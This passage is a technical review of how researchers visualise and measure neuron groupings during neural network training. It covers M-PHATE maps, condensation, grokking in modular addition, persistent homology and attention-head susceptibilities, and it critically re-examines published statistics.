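The adjusted Rand index equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose eight neurons form two groups of four, and one neuron then switches groups. The old and new groupings agree on 21 of the 28 pairs of neurons, which gives a Rand index of 0.75. Random groups of the same sizes would agree on about 0.505 of the pairs, so the adjusted index is (0.75 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or about 0.49.

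Each index in the table is averaged over the four task changes, six choices for the number of groups (three to eight) and 20 random starts. The loss is the validation loss after the last task, averaged over all five tasks.

| Scenario | Rehearsal, loss / index | Adagrad, loss / index | Adam, loss / index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.047 / 0.741 | 0.104 / 0.772 | 0.042 / 0.716 |
| Domain | 0.709 / 0.719 | 0.462 / 0.768 | 1.062 / 0.740 |
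| Class | 2.904 / 0.614 | 1.884 / 0.632 | 4.156 / 0.466 |

Class learning with Adam has both the lowest index and the highest loss. Gigante and colleagues describe the index and the loss as strongly negatively correlated, although their preprint gives the correlation as 0.94, without a minus sign. Pearson's correlation for the nine pairs in the table is −0.95, so the missing sign is probably a misprint. But a few extreme values can strongly affect Pearson's correlation. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is weaker, at −0.68.

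The strong correlation depends on class learning. The other six combinations show almost no relationship, with a Pearson's correlation of −0.12 and a rank correlation of 0.09. The average index is nearly the same for task learning (0.743) and domain learning (0.742), although the average loss is more than eleven times as high for domain learning.

Losses are also hard to compare between scenarios. If the networks use the standard cross-entropy loss, a network that gives every answer the same probability has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) with two outputs and ln 10 (about 2.30) with ten. Class learning would therefore tend to have a higher loss even without more forgetting.

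The fairest comparison is between Adam with and without rehearsal. In class learning, rehearsal raised the index from 0.466 to 0.614 and cut the loss by 30%. In domain learning, it cut the loss by a third, but the index fell slightly, from 0.740 to 0.719. A network can therefore forget less without better preserving its groups of neurons.

Adagrad has the highest index in every scenario. Its adjustments get smaller as training goes on, so the neurons may stay in their groups partly because they change less. This isn't always an advantage, since Adagrad also has the highest loss in task learning. The paper's text ranks rehearsal first, Adagrad second and Adam third. This ranking may refer to accuracy, since Adagrad has the highest index and rehearsal never has the lowest loss.

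Another problem is that the index compares groups in the drawing, not groups of response profiles. M-PHATE links each neuron to itself at earlier points in training. This tends to hold a slowly changing neuron in place even if its response no longer resembles its neighbours'. A low index could therefore mean that the neurons changed quickly, whether or not they formed new groups. Grouping the response profiles directly would avoid this problem.

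Gigante and colleagues think that crossing paths show neurons taking on new functions, which damages performance on earlier tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it. To find out whether regrouping causes forgetting or merely accompanies it, one could restore the earlier weights of the neurons that switched groups and see whether performance on the old tasks recovers more than when the same is done to other neurons. Park and colleagues did a similar test with ConceptEvo.

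### Spread in the drawing and performance on new data

The generalisation experiment compares eight networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and trained for 300 epochs. One is an ordinary MNIST network. Five others use regularisation, which is meant to reduce overfitting. Two penalise large weights, two penalise large activations, and one uses dropout, which silences a random half of the neurons at each training step. The last two networks have nothing general to learn, because one trains on MNIST with shuffled labels and the other on images of random pixels.

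For each network, Gigante and colleagues calculated the variance of the neurons' positions in the drawing at each epoch and added up these variances. They compared this total with the gap between validation loss and training loss, where a large gap suggests that the network has memorised its training data. Networks whose neurons were more spread out tended to have smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.98, or −0.95 when the analysis was repeated with training images. The table shows six of the eight networks. L1 penalties add up absolute values, and L2 penalties add up squares.

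| Network | Gap | Spread | Gap, repeat | Spread, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.09 | 382 | −0.09 | 59 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.02 | 141 | 0.02 | 77 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 0.03 | 50 | 0.04 | 35 |
| L1 penalty on activations | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Random pixels | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The order is unlikely to be due to chance. If the spread were unrelated to the gap, a rank correlation this strong would occur about once in 5,000 experiments of this size. The size of the spread is much less stable. In the repeat, the dropout network's spread fell from 382 to 59, below that of the network with an L1 penalty on its weights. The gap also changed for some networks, although it does not depend on which images go into the drawing. The networks were therefore probably trained again, which would make the repeat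 a small replication.

Gigante and colleagues argue that the shuffled-label network has a small spread because memorising random labels requires it to find tiny differences between images of the same digit. Most images will not match such specific criteria, so most neurons will stay quiet for any given image and therefore resemble each other. They suggest that penalising activations has a similar effect.

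This explanation fits poorly with how M-PHATE compares neurons. Suppose two neurons each respond to just one image out of 100, and not the same one. Their raw activations are nearly identical, because both are zero on the other 98 images. But M-PHATE z-scores the activations, and the correlation between these two neurons is −0.01, so it treats them as unrelated even though both are usually inactive.

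The shuffled-label network also probably did not memorise much. Gigante and colleagues shuffled only the training labels, so the network had no way to learn the correct ones. Its cross-entropy loss on validation images should therefore be at least about 2.30, the loss from guessing. The gap between training and validation loss was 0.15, so the training loss would have been at least about 2.15, barely better than guessing. The small spread may be a sign that the network had learned very little.

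For dropout, the proposed explanation is that silencing a neuron keeps it from receiving exactly the same training signal as the others, so the neurons become more varied and the network relies less on small differences between training images. This could be right, but dropout also distorts the gap between training and validation loss, because training software normally measures the training loss with some neurons silenced and the validation loss with all of them working. This would explain why the dropout network seems to do better on new images than on its training images, and it makes the network look better relative to the other networks.

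These eight networks are good evidence that spread can distinguish very different kinds of training. They are much weaker evidence that it can help someone choose between two reasonable designs, because the gaps of the three best networks in the table differ by only 0.12, and much of that difference may come from how dropout affects the training loss. Gigante and colleagues also reported results on CIFAR-10 in their response to the conference's reviewers, but the preprint includes only the MNIST experiments. A better test would be to train many networks of each kind from different random starts and check whether spread predicts the gap within each kind.

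### A recurrent network that reads reaching movements

Xie and colleagues used MM-PHATE, the version for recurrent networks, to study how their 20-neuron network learned to identify which of eight directions a monkey was reaching in. The network has long short-term memory (LSTM) neurons, whose gates control what they keep from one time-step to the next. It reached 74% accuracy on validation data, compared with 12.5% for guessing among equally common directions.

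They measured how scattered the 20 neurons are in the drawing at a given time-step and epoch, and call this the intra-step entropy. The method estimates the density *f* of points in the drawing and then calculates

$$-\int f(y)\,\ln f(y)\,dy.$$

Entropy increases as the points spread out. Doubling all the distances in a three-dimensional drawing adds 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, to the entropy. This entropy describes the layout of the drawing and does not directly measure how much information the network holds. It is also a rough estimate because there are only 20 points.

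Each recording has 600 time-steps, and the entropy of the early and late ones developed differently:

| Epochs | Early time-steps | Late time-steps | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | Little change | Little change | Accuracy still low |
| 30 to 50 | Entropy falls | Entropy rises | Accuracy starts to rise |
| 50 to 90 | Entropy rises | Entropy rises to a peak | Validation accuracy levels off near epoch 90 |
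| After 90 | Entropy keeps rising | Entropy falls | Overfitting |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the network first compresses the less useful early activity and expands the later activity. Once overfitting begins, the early activity becomes more varied in ways that do not help with new recordings.

### Checking the interpretation without the drawing

They tested this conclusion in three ways. The first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the reach direction from the 20 activations at one time-step. For late time-steps, the probes' accuracy on test recordings rose steadily and then levelled off. For early time-steps, it peaked around epochs 50 to 60 and then fell, while accuracy on the training recordings pulled ahead. This is the best support for the conclusion because the probes don't use the drawing.

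For the second test, Xie and colleagues set part of the input to zero without retraining the network. Accuracy with only the early part peaked in the middle of training and then declined, while accuracy with only the late part improved gradually. After about epoch 80, the two were similar and well below the accuracy with the complete input, so the network needs both parts. Xie and colleagues also take the mid-training peak as a sign of early shortcuts that fail on new data, but they show accuracies only for training recordings, which cannot establish that. Some of the loss in accuracy may also come simply from the fact that the network was not trained on half-empty recordings.

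The third test measured the mutual information between the neurons' activations and the reach direction, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It rose during training and was higher for late time-steps. After overfitting began, it stopped rising for early time-steps, although entropy at those time-steps kept growing. Xie and colleagues describe this as measuring the total information about the direction, but they average the values for single neurons, which misses information that neurons carry jointly. For example, if the answer is "left" whenever exactly one of two neurons is active, the pair gives the answer even though neither neuron may reveal anything alone.

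Late time-steps would probably be more informative anyway, because the network has received more of the recording by then. The deterioration of the early ones is more interesting. Xie and colleagues chose time-step 350 as the boundary between early and late by looking at where the entropy trends diverged, so the boundary is not independent of the drawing. But they also report the probe results for each time-step separately, which show the same difference.

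Overfitting is unsurprising here because the dataset has only 193 recordings, while the network's output layer receives the activations from all 600 time-steps, or 12,000 numbers per recording. The probes would have revealed the problem without MM-PHATE. The drawing was useful because it suggested a difference between early and late time-steps that was worth testing. The five other projection methods did not clearly show this difference.

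### Two kinds of neuron

Xie and colleagues also measured how widely each neuron's position varies across the time-steps of one epoch, which they call the inter-step entropy. It is high for a neuron whose response profile changes a lot during a recording. For some neurons, the entropy stayed high throughout training and peaked around epoch 80, while for others it dropped sharply in the later epochs.

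To separate the two kinds of neurons, they used a version of k-means that can match curves of similar shape even when the rises and falls come at slightly different epochs. This gave groups of 12 and 8 neurons, and they built a smaller network from each. The network built from the neurons that kept changing across time-steps had much higher training and validation accuracy.

That supports the idea that the two groups differ in usefulness. But the groups also differ in size, and the neurons kept in each small network lose the signals they used to receive from the removed ones. Comparing each group with many random groups of the same size would show how much of the difference comes from the neurons' behaviour over time.

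### Less spread does not always mean memorisation

The reaching data also provide a better test of the idea that memorising networks have little spread. Xie and colleagues trained networks of 100 neurons with the labels shuffled for some of the directions, using ten random versions of each amount of shuffling. Most of these networks reached a training loss near zero, so unlike the MNIST network with shuffled labels, they had memorised their data. Networks trained with more wrong labels had lower intra-step entropy at the final epoch, which agrees with the 2019 result.

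With correct labels, intra-step entropy in networks of 10 to 50 neurons generally rose instead as overfitting began. Someone who used low spread as a warning of memorisation would therefore miss ordinary overfitting, the more common problem. The spread seems to depend on what the network memorises as well as how much.

### Recognising activities from a phone's sensors

Xie and colleagues repeated the analysis on a network of 30 LSTM neurons that recognises six activities, such as walking and sitting, from a smartphone's motion sensors. The network trained for 1,000 epochs and reached 84% validation accuracy.

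Around epoch 7, the neurons' movement through the drawing over the course of a recording reversed direction. To measure this, Xie and colleagues took the average position of the neurons at each time-step and followed it from the start of the recording to the end. They then calculated

$$A=\frac{\text{net movement along a chosen axis}}{\text{total distance travelled}},$$

which lies between −1 and 1. For example, a path that goes three units forward along the axis and one unit back has *A* = 2/4 = 0.5. In the network, *A* changed from negative to positive around epoch 7, at the same time as accuracy rose sharply. Which end of the axis counts as positive is arbitrary, so the change of sign matters but the signs themselves do not.

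Later in training, the entropy of the late time-steps levelled off and then dropped, and validation accuracy improved during the drop. In the reaching network, the late time-steps also lost entropy, but validation accuracy had already stopped improving. A drop in entropy can therefore accompany either useful learning or overfitting, and validation accuracy is needed to tell which.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the two networks differ because the activity data are simpler, with six principal components covering 95% of the variance, compared with 35 for the reaching data. The networks' designs may also matter, because the reaching network passes all its time-steps to the output layer, while the activity network seems to pass on only the last one. If so, training puts more pressure on the activity network to gather information at the end of the recording. Training both designs on both datasets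 would separate the two explanations.

### From a resting point to an orbit

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) gives the most complete account of a change during training, using simpler drawings. Torre, Viscione and colleagues trained recurrent networks to imitate a hidden Markov model, which jumps at random between hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing certain symbols. Their simplest example has two states. One produces the first symbol 99% of the time, and the other produces the third symbol 99% of the time. The model has a 5% chance of switching states at each step.

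The analysed networks have 150 neurons and receive 100 random numbers at each step. Training compares the overall distribution of the network's symbol sequences with that of the model's sequences, because two random sequences would rarely match symbol by symbol.

Torre and colleagues used PCA to plot the activations of all the neurons together, with one point for each moment. The activity first settled at a single resting point, then became unstable, and finally began to travel around a closed orbit. In the two-state case, the orbit had two slow regions, one for each main symbol, with fast passages between them.

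They confirmed the change by calculating eigenvalues, which describe how a small disturbance grows or shrinks at each step. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, a disturbance shrinks to 35% of its size in ten steps, and with 1.1 it grows to 2.6 times its size. Complex eigenvalues also make it rotate. Eigenvalues indicating instability appeared just before the orbit formed, followed by complex ones. The loss, which had levelled off, fell again at this point. The eigenvalues come from the network's weights and activations, so this evidence does not depend on the projection.

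The same sequence occurred in networks imitating six different hidden Markov models. The more complicated models produced several orbits, each joining a pair of slow regions.

The random input keeps the trained network's activity moving around the orbit in the drawing. When Torre and colleagues removed this input, the activity returned to a single resting point. The orbit grows as the variance of the input increases. The drawing alone could easily suggest that the network goes around its orbit by itself, as the system in the Hopf test for MM-PHATE does.

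Torre and colleagues also found which neurons start the jumps. In the two-state network, two groups of three "kick neurons" are silent while the activity stays in a slow region. Larger groups of neurons accumulate the random input until it pushes one group of kick neurons past its threshold, which sends the activity towards the other region. Silencing the kick neurons kept the activity trapped where it was. Doubling their activity made the network overshoot the other region, while similar changes to control neurons left the switching intact.

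These interventions show that the kick neurons cause the jumps, which the drawings alone could not establish. However, the hidden Markov models were simple and symmetrical. Torre and colleagues also analysed only successful training runs, so their results don't show whether an unsuccessful network gets stuck at the resting point, fails to leave the unstable stage, or forms an orbit that produces the wrong symbols.

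## Why do neurons form groups as training proceeds?

Neuron maps can show groups forming during training, such as the neurons that pick out the digit 8, but not why they form. But for two kinds of small network, researchers understand training well enough to predict which neurons will end up in the same group, and therefore what a neuron map should look like.

### Weight vectors that turn the same way

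If a network's weights start very small, the weight vectors of neurons in the same layer often turn towards a few shared directions. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses "condensation" for this tendency of neurons to form groups with similar outputs.

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of *m* tanh neurons. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The network's output is

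$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\tanh(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $w_j$ contains neuron *j*'s incoming weights and bias, and $a_j$ is its output weight. (The input *x* has an extra entry of 1, which multiplies the bias.) Let $e_i$ be the network's output on example *i* minus the correct answer $y_i$. Training on the squared error in very small steps changes the weights at the rate

$$\dot w_j=-\frac{a_j}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i\,\tanh'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

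While the weights are tiny, $w_j\cdot x_i$ is close to zero, where the slope of tanh is 1. The formula then becomes

$$\dot w_j\approx a_j v,\qquad v=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i x_i.$$

The vector *v* depends on the data and the current errors but is the same for every neuron. Training therefore pushes all the weight vectors along one line, in the direction of *v* if $a_j$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The output weight $a_j$ changes at the rate $v\cdot w_j$, so a neuron that points along *v* gets a larger output weight, which strengthens the push. The part of $w_j$ along *v* grows exponentially, while the part at right angles to *v* keeps its tiny starting size.

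For example, suppose there are two training examples, *x* = 1 with answer 2 and *x* = 2 with answer 1. The network's output is nearly zero at first, so *v* is about (2, 1.5), which has length 2.5. Two neurons start with output weights of 0.001 and weight vectors of length 0.001, at right angles to *v* and opposite to each other. Their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is −1. After time *t*, the part of each vector along *v* is 0.001 sinh(2.5*t*). At *t* = 1.2 this is 0.01, ten times the part at right angles to *v*. Both vectors are now within 6° of *v*, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. A neuron that started with an output weight of −0.001 would point the opposite way.

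Neurons that point along *v* and neurons that point against it respond in opposite ways, so their correlation is about −1. A map built on 1 − |*r*| should therefore show one clump early in training, while a map built on z-scored distances should show two.

The two-example network is a poor test of this prediction because it has only one input. The output of a tanh neuron with tiny weights is almost linear in that input, so any two such neurons have a correlation of about 1 or −1 even before training. With many inputs, the correlation can start near zero, so the map can show it changing during training.

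### How many directions?

The argument depends on how the activation function behaves near zero. In *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training* (2022), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues define its multiplicity as the order of its first non-zero derivative at zero. They tested three functions on a network with five inputs and 50 hidden neurons:

| Activation function | Behaviour near zero | Multiplicity | Lines found |
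|---|---|---|---|
| tanh *z* | like *z* | 1 | 1 |
| *z* tanh *z* | like *z*² | 2 | 2 |
| *z*² tanh *z* | like *z*³ | 3 | 3 |

Each line has two directions, so Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the maximum number of directions is twice the multiplicity. They prove this for multiplicity 1 with any number of inputs, and for any multiplicity with a single input. In the second case, the ratio of the weight to the bias must solve a polynomial equation whose degree is the multiplicity, so there are at most that many lines. Their evidence for the general case is experimental.

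A rough calculation suggests why *z* tanh *z* gives two lines even with five inputs. Its slope near zero is 2*z*, so the push on a neuron becomes $a_j M w_j$, where all the neurons share the matrix *M*. Repeatedly applying a matrix turns a vector towards the matrix's dominant eigenvector. If the output weights keep their signs, neurons with positive output weights turn towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and neurons with negative output weights turn towards the eigenvector with the smallest.

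Zhou and colleagues display the results as heatmaps, with a row and a column for each neuron and a colour for the cosine similarity of each pair. Groups appear as solid blocks when similar neurons are next to each other. A heatmap shows every pair's similarity directly, so it avoids the distortion of a projection, but it becomes hard to read with thousands of neurons.

The same pattern appeared in a larger image network trained on CIFAR-10. In its first fully connected layer, tanh neurons aligned along one line and *z* tanh *z* neurons along two. These results apply only to the start of training, which the paper defines as the period before the loss falls to 70% of its initial value.

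### What happens to the groups later

As training continues, the number of groups usually increases. Xu, Zhang and Zhou show this with 100 ReLU (rectified linear) neurons that learn a curve made of four ReLU pieces. The neurons first gather in a few directions and then spread over more, which lets the network fit more detail.

Condensation can be clearer in neurons' responses than in their weights. The overview describes a network with a single convolutional layer of 32 filters, trained on MNIST from very small weights until it classified every training image correctly. At the start, neither the filters' weights nor their outputs on 70,000 images formed groups. At the end both did, but the groups were sharper in the outputs. One possible reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so filters with somewhat different weights can still respond alike. A neuron map could therefore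 show groups that are only partly visible when comparing weights.

The degree of condensation also differs between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, neurons formed pronounced groups in the last convolutional layer but not in the first.

Whether neurons condense also depends on the size of the starting weights. *Phase Diagram for Two-layer ReLU Neural Networks at Infinite-width Limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) identifies three regimes as the number of neurons grows without limit. With large starting weights, the change in the weight vectors relative to their starting size shrinks to zero, and the neurons do not condense. With small starting weights, the relative change grows without limit, and the neurons condense clearly. A critical regime between the two shows slight condensation. A wide network with large starting weights can therefore fit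 its data while its neuron map hardly changes, so a lack of groups does not mean that the network has learned nothing.

Dropout can cause condensation even from ordinary starting weights. Xu and colleagues suggest that because dropout silences random neurons, the remaining ones must be able to do the same job, which makes them more alike. In the main M-PHATE experiment on generalisation, by contrast, the dropout network had the most spread-out neurons. Both observations could be correct if dropout creates tight groups that are far apart, because the total spread includes the gaps between groups. Measuring the spread within and between groups separately would help test this explanation.

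### Weight decay and late grouping

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, can also make neurons form groups when the starting weights are large. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 200 ReLU neurons, one input and four training examples. The network had fitted the examples by epoch 447, but its neurons still pointed in many directions. Their weights shrank until around epoch 16,000, then stayed nearly constant in size while the neurons drew together into two tight groups. The error on new data also fell long after the training error had.

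The explanation starts from the fact that weight decay prevents a perfect fit. The errors that remain after the initial fitting are approximately

$$e=-\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, *y* contains the correct answers, and *K* measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the outputs. For a single example, *K* is just a number. If *K* is 99λ, the remaining error is 1% of the correct answer, and if *K* falls to 9λ, it is 10%. Shrinking the weights reduces *K*, so the remaining errors grow.

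These errors affect which way the neurons turn. For each direction θ, let *q*(θ) be the average, over the training examples, of the error multiplied by the output of a neuron with weights of length 1 in that direction. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards lower values of *q* and collect at its valleys, while those with negative output weights turn towards higher values and collect at its peaks. Larger errors make the valleys deeper and the peaks higher. With *n* training examples, *q* has at most 4*n* valleys and peaks in total, or 16 here, so many of the 200 neurons have to share a direction.

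The theorems behind this account rely on simplifying assumptions, such as that each neuron stays active on the same examples while the weights shrink. The same researchers also trained a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) to apply pairs of simple operations. With strong weight decay, the weight vectors in its first layer lined up, and the transformer did much better on unseen combinations of operations. This agrees with the theory, but weight decay may also help with new combinations for other reasons.

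### Neurons that add numbers on a circle

Grokking is when a network starts to do well on new data long after fitting its training data. Researchers often study it with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 23, for instance, 15 + 10 = 2, because the sum wraps round to 0 after 22.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) were among those who found that trained networks place the numbers round a circle and add them by rotation, according to He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. He and colleagues themselves analyse a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and a modulus of *p* = 23. After training, a neuron's input weight for the number *j* is

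$$\alpha\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{p}+\varphi\right).$$

The frequency *k*, a whole number from 1 to 11, is the number of times the wave repeats over the 23 numbers. The phase φ determines where the wave starts. The neuron's output weights follow a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase. The 512 neurons cover all 11 frequencies, and the phases within each frequency are spread roughly evenly.

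The network needs this spread. To simplify the mathematics, He and colleagues analyse neurons that square their summed input. Swapping ReLU for squaring after training left the network's accuracy at 100%, so the simplification is reasonable. With ω = 2π*k*/*p*, a neuron's contribution to the score for answer *j* to the sum *x* + *y* is then proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos\omega(x+y-j)+2\cos(\omega j+2\varphi)+\cos\big(\omega(x+y+j)+4\varphi\big)\Big].$$

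The first term in the brackets is largest for the correct answer and does not depend on the phase. The other two terms are noise, which cancels completely in a group of four neurons with phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Across these neurons, 2φ takes the values 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, while 4φ alternates between 0° and 180° (after removing full turns). The noise cancels only because the neurons respond differently.

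To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the possible sums with strong weight decay, and observed three stages:

1. The network memorises. It gets the training sums right, along with their mirror images (such as 5 + 3 if it trained on 3 + 5), but fails on the rest. Each neuron contains a mixture of growing frequencies.
2. The strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. The error on new sums drops sharply. This stage ends around step 10,000.
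3. Weight decay dominates and slowly raises the accuracy on new sums towards 100%.

A neuron map should therefore show clear frequency groups only from the second stage onwards, even though accuracy on the training sums is already perfect by the end of the first.

### Which frequencies win?

Each neuron starts with random weights, which contain every frequency. He and colleagues studied how these frequencies compete in networks that start with small weights and train on all the sums. A frequency's growth depends on its current strength and on the gap between its output phase and twice its input phase. It grows faster when the gap is small, and the gap closes during training. A frequency that starts strong and with a small gap outgrows the others exponentially and eventually dominates the neuron.

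In ordinary condensation, the data push all the neurons towards the same few directions. Modular addition with a prime modulus doesn't favour any frequency, because multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other without changing the task. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron gets.

When the modulus is not prime, some frequencies differ from others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) counts the frequencies learned from 500 random starts for each network design. With a modulus of 66, networks that learned frequency 22 or 33 had substantially fewer neurons for it than for other frequencies. The waves at these two frequencies are especially simple, repeating every three and every two numbers respectively. With a modulus of 91, networks that learned frequency 15 were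 more likely to learn multiples of 5, so learning one frequency can be related to learning others.

The training method also affects how many frequencies a network needs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained in the standard way with Adam needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their full test accuracy, while those trained with an alternative learning rule called DFC needed 9.3.

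### When members of one group look unrelated

The modular-addition network is a good test for neuron maps because we know which neurons belong together. Take two neurons with the same frequency whose phases differ by Δ. If their response profiles are pure cosine waves, the correlation between them is

$$r=\cos\Delta.$$

The same formula holds for the neurons' summed inputs over all pairs of numbers. Squaring these inputs changes their correlation to 0.4 + 0.6 cos 2Δ. The table shows the resulting correlation distance between the two neurons.

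| Phase difference Δ | *r*, cosine waves | $1-\lvert r\rvert$ | *r*, after squaring | $1-\lvert r\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neurons with different frequencies have a correlation of 0 and therefore a distance of 1. For cosine waves, two neurons in the same group with phases 90° apart are also at distance 1, so the map would show them as unrelated even though they work together to cancel noise.

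Under the z-scored distance, the cosine profiles for one frequency lie exactly on a circle, in order of phase, so an accurate neuron map would show a ring for each frequency. But each ring needs two dimensions of its own, so 11 frequencies need 22 dimensions, and no flat map can show them all without distortion. Colouring each neuron by the strongest frequency in its weights is a simple way to identify the groups.

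### Measuring groups without a drawing

We can look for groups without a projection by treating the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as link strengths. A good division has strong links within groups and weak links between them. To measure this, the normalised cut takes the total strength of the links leaving each group, divides it by the total strength of all links attached to that group's neurons, and sums these ratios over the groups.

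Suppose neurons A and B each connect to neurons C and D in the next layer. The links A–C and B–D each have strength 3, and the links A–D and B–C each have strength 1. Grouping A with C and B with D gives a normalised cut of 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Grouping A with D and B with C gives 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5, so the first grouping is better.

This method finds groups in the wiring, which can differ from groups of neurons that respond alike. In the modular-addition network, most neurons have sizeable links to most numbers and answers, whatever the neuron's frequency, so clustering the wiring would probably miss the frequency groups.

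Persistent homology instead uses distances between neurons. It begins with every neuron as a separate component and gradually raises a threshold, joining any two neurons whose distance is no greater than the threshold. For four neurons on a line at positions 0, 1, 7 and 9, the components merge as follows:

| Threshold | Components |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | {0}, {1}, {7}, {9} |
| From 1 to just below 2 | {0, 1}, {7}, {9} |
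| From 2 to just below 6 | {0, 1}, {7, 9} |
| 6 and above | {0, 1, 7, 9} |

Two components persist over the widest range of thresholds, from 2 to 6, which suggests two groups. The method also records the thresholds at which each loop forms and fills in.

Persistent homology correctly recovers the frequency groups in an idealised modular-addition network. Suppose each of the 11 frequencies has 12 neurons with phases 30° apart, and we scale all the input-weight vectors to length 1. The neurons of each frequency then form a ring. Neighbours on a ring join at a distance threshold of 0.52, while neurons with different frequencies are 1.41 apart. Between these thresholds there are 11 components, each containing one loop. A chain of close neighbours connects each group, even though some of its members are uncorrelated.

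### Training with shuffled labels

Real networks are less tidy. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) applies persistent homology to networks with five hidden layers trained on Fashion-MNIST. Each point is one neuron's incoming weights, recorded at 22 checkpoints over 100 epochs. Five networks had correct labels, five had labels shuffled once before training, and five had labels reshuffled every epoch. All three sets used the same five random starts.

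The table gives averages over the five networks. Loop persistence is the sum of the threshold ranges over which loops last, averaged over training, with all the weight vectors scaled to length 1.

| Labels | Accuracy on training labels given | Test accuracy | Loop persistence, third layer | Loop persistence, fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.51% | 89.39% | 4.359 | 5.215 |
| Shuffled once | 67.94% | 10.29% | 2.743 | 5.134 |
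| Reshuffled every epoch | 10.00% | 10.00% | 2.575 | 4.115 |

In the third layer, which Gogulapati used for the main comparisons, correct labels gave higher loop persistence than either kind of shuffling for all five random starts. The exact test gave *p* = 0.0625 for both comparisons, or 0.4375 after correction for multiple tests. With five random starts, this test cannot give a value below 0.0625, so neither comparison could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is worth repeating with more networks. The fourth layer shows almost no difference between correct labels and labels shuffled once, so even if the third-layer result is confirmed, it might not apply to the whole network.

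On average, the sum of the thresholds at which components merge fell during training in every layer and for all three kinds of labels. It fell even in the networks with reshuffled labels, whose accuracy stayed at 10%, so weight vectors can get closer in direction without the network learning its task. A smaller sum also does not necessarily mean that the neurons have formed groups. In the example with four neurons, the merging thresholds are 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. Four evenly spaced neurons at 0, 3, 6 and 9 have the same sum but no groups.

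Gogulapati also tested whether topology from the first five epochs could identify which kind of labels a network had received. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for simpler measurements such as the loss, the size of the weights and the distances between neurons. Combining the two also gave 60.0%, and guessing would give 33.3%. The difference between 60.0% and 66.7% is one network out of 15, which is too small to rank the methods, but the test gives no evidence that topology adds useful information. Topological measures can also largely repeat simpler ones. Girrbach and colleagues, whom Gogulapati cites, found that a measure based on the network's graph depended substantially on the variance of the network's weights.

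Gogulapati labels several other analyses as exploratory, including comparisons across all five layers, correlations between changes in topology and changes in quantities such as the loss, and PCA plots and clustering of complete training runs. All of them reuse the same 15 networks, so they can suggest new experiments but do not independently confirm the third-layer result.

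## What do such views show in language models?

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. It is harder to map than an image classifier, partly because it is larger. Pythia-6.9B, an openly released model with 6.9 billion weights, has about half a million neurons, while the MNIST network that Gigante and colleagues drew with M-PHATE had 192. The examples also differ, because each one is a token in its context, and the same token can be used in different ways. An asterisk can mean multiplication in one text and mark italics in another.

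Single neurons are often hard to interpret. Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron can help represent many concepts. Many studies therefore follow attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, or learned features, which are directions in the space of activations that a separate algorithm finds.

### Tying tokens to attention heads

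Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, follow attention heads through training. Their plots are example maps in which each point is a token in context. But a token's position depends on its susceptibilities, one for each head, rather than on the activations it causes.

A susceptibility measures how a head is tied to the prediction of a particular token. Let $\ell_{xy}(w)=-\log p(y\mid x,w)$ be the loss on token *y* after context *x* when the model has weights *w*. The loss is high when the model thinks *y* unlikely. Let *L*(*w*) be the average loss over the training text. For a head *C*, let $\phi_C(w)$ be the change in *L* when only that head's weights differ from their values at the checkpoint. The susceptibility is

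$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

The covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. Here it is calculated across small random changes to the weights, and a change is exponentially less likely the more it raises the average loss. An algorithm called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics generates these changes by adding noise to ordinary training steps.

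Wang and colleagues say the head "expresses" the token *y* when the susceptibility is negative, which means that changes to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to make *y* less likely. They say the head "suppresses" *y* when the susceptibility is positive, which means that such changes tend to make *y* more likely.

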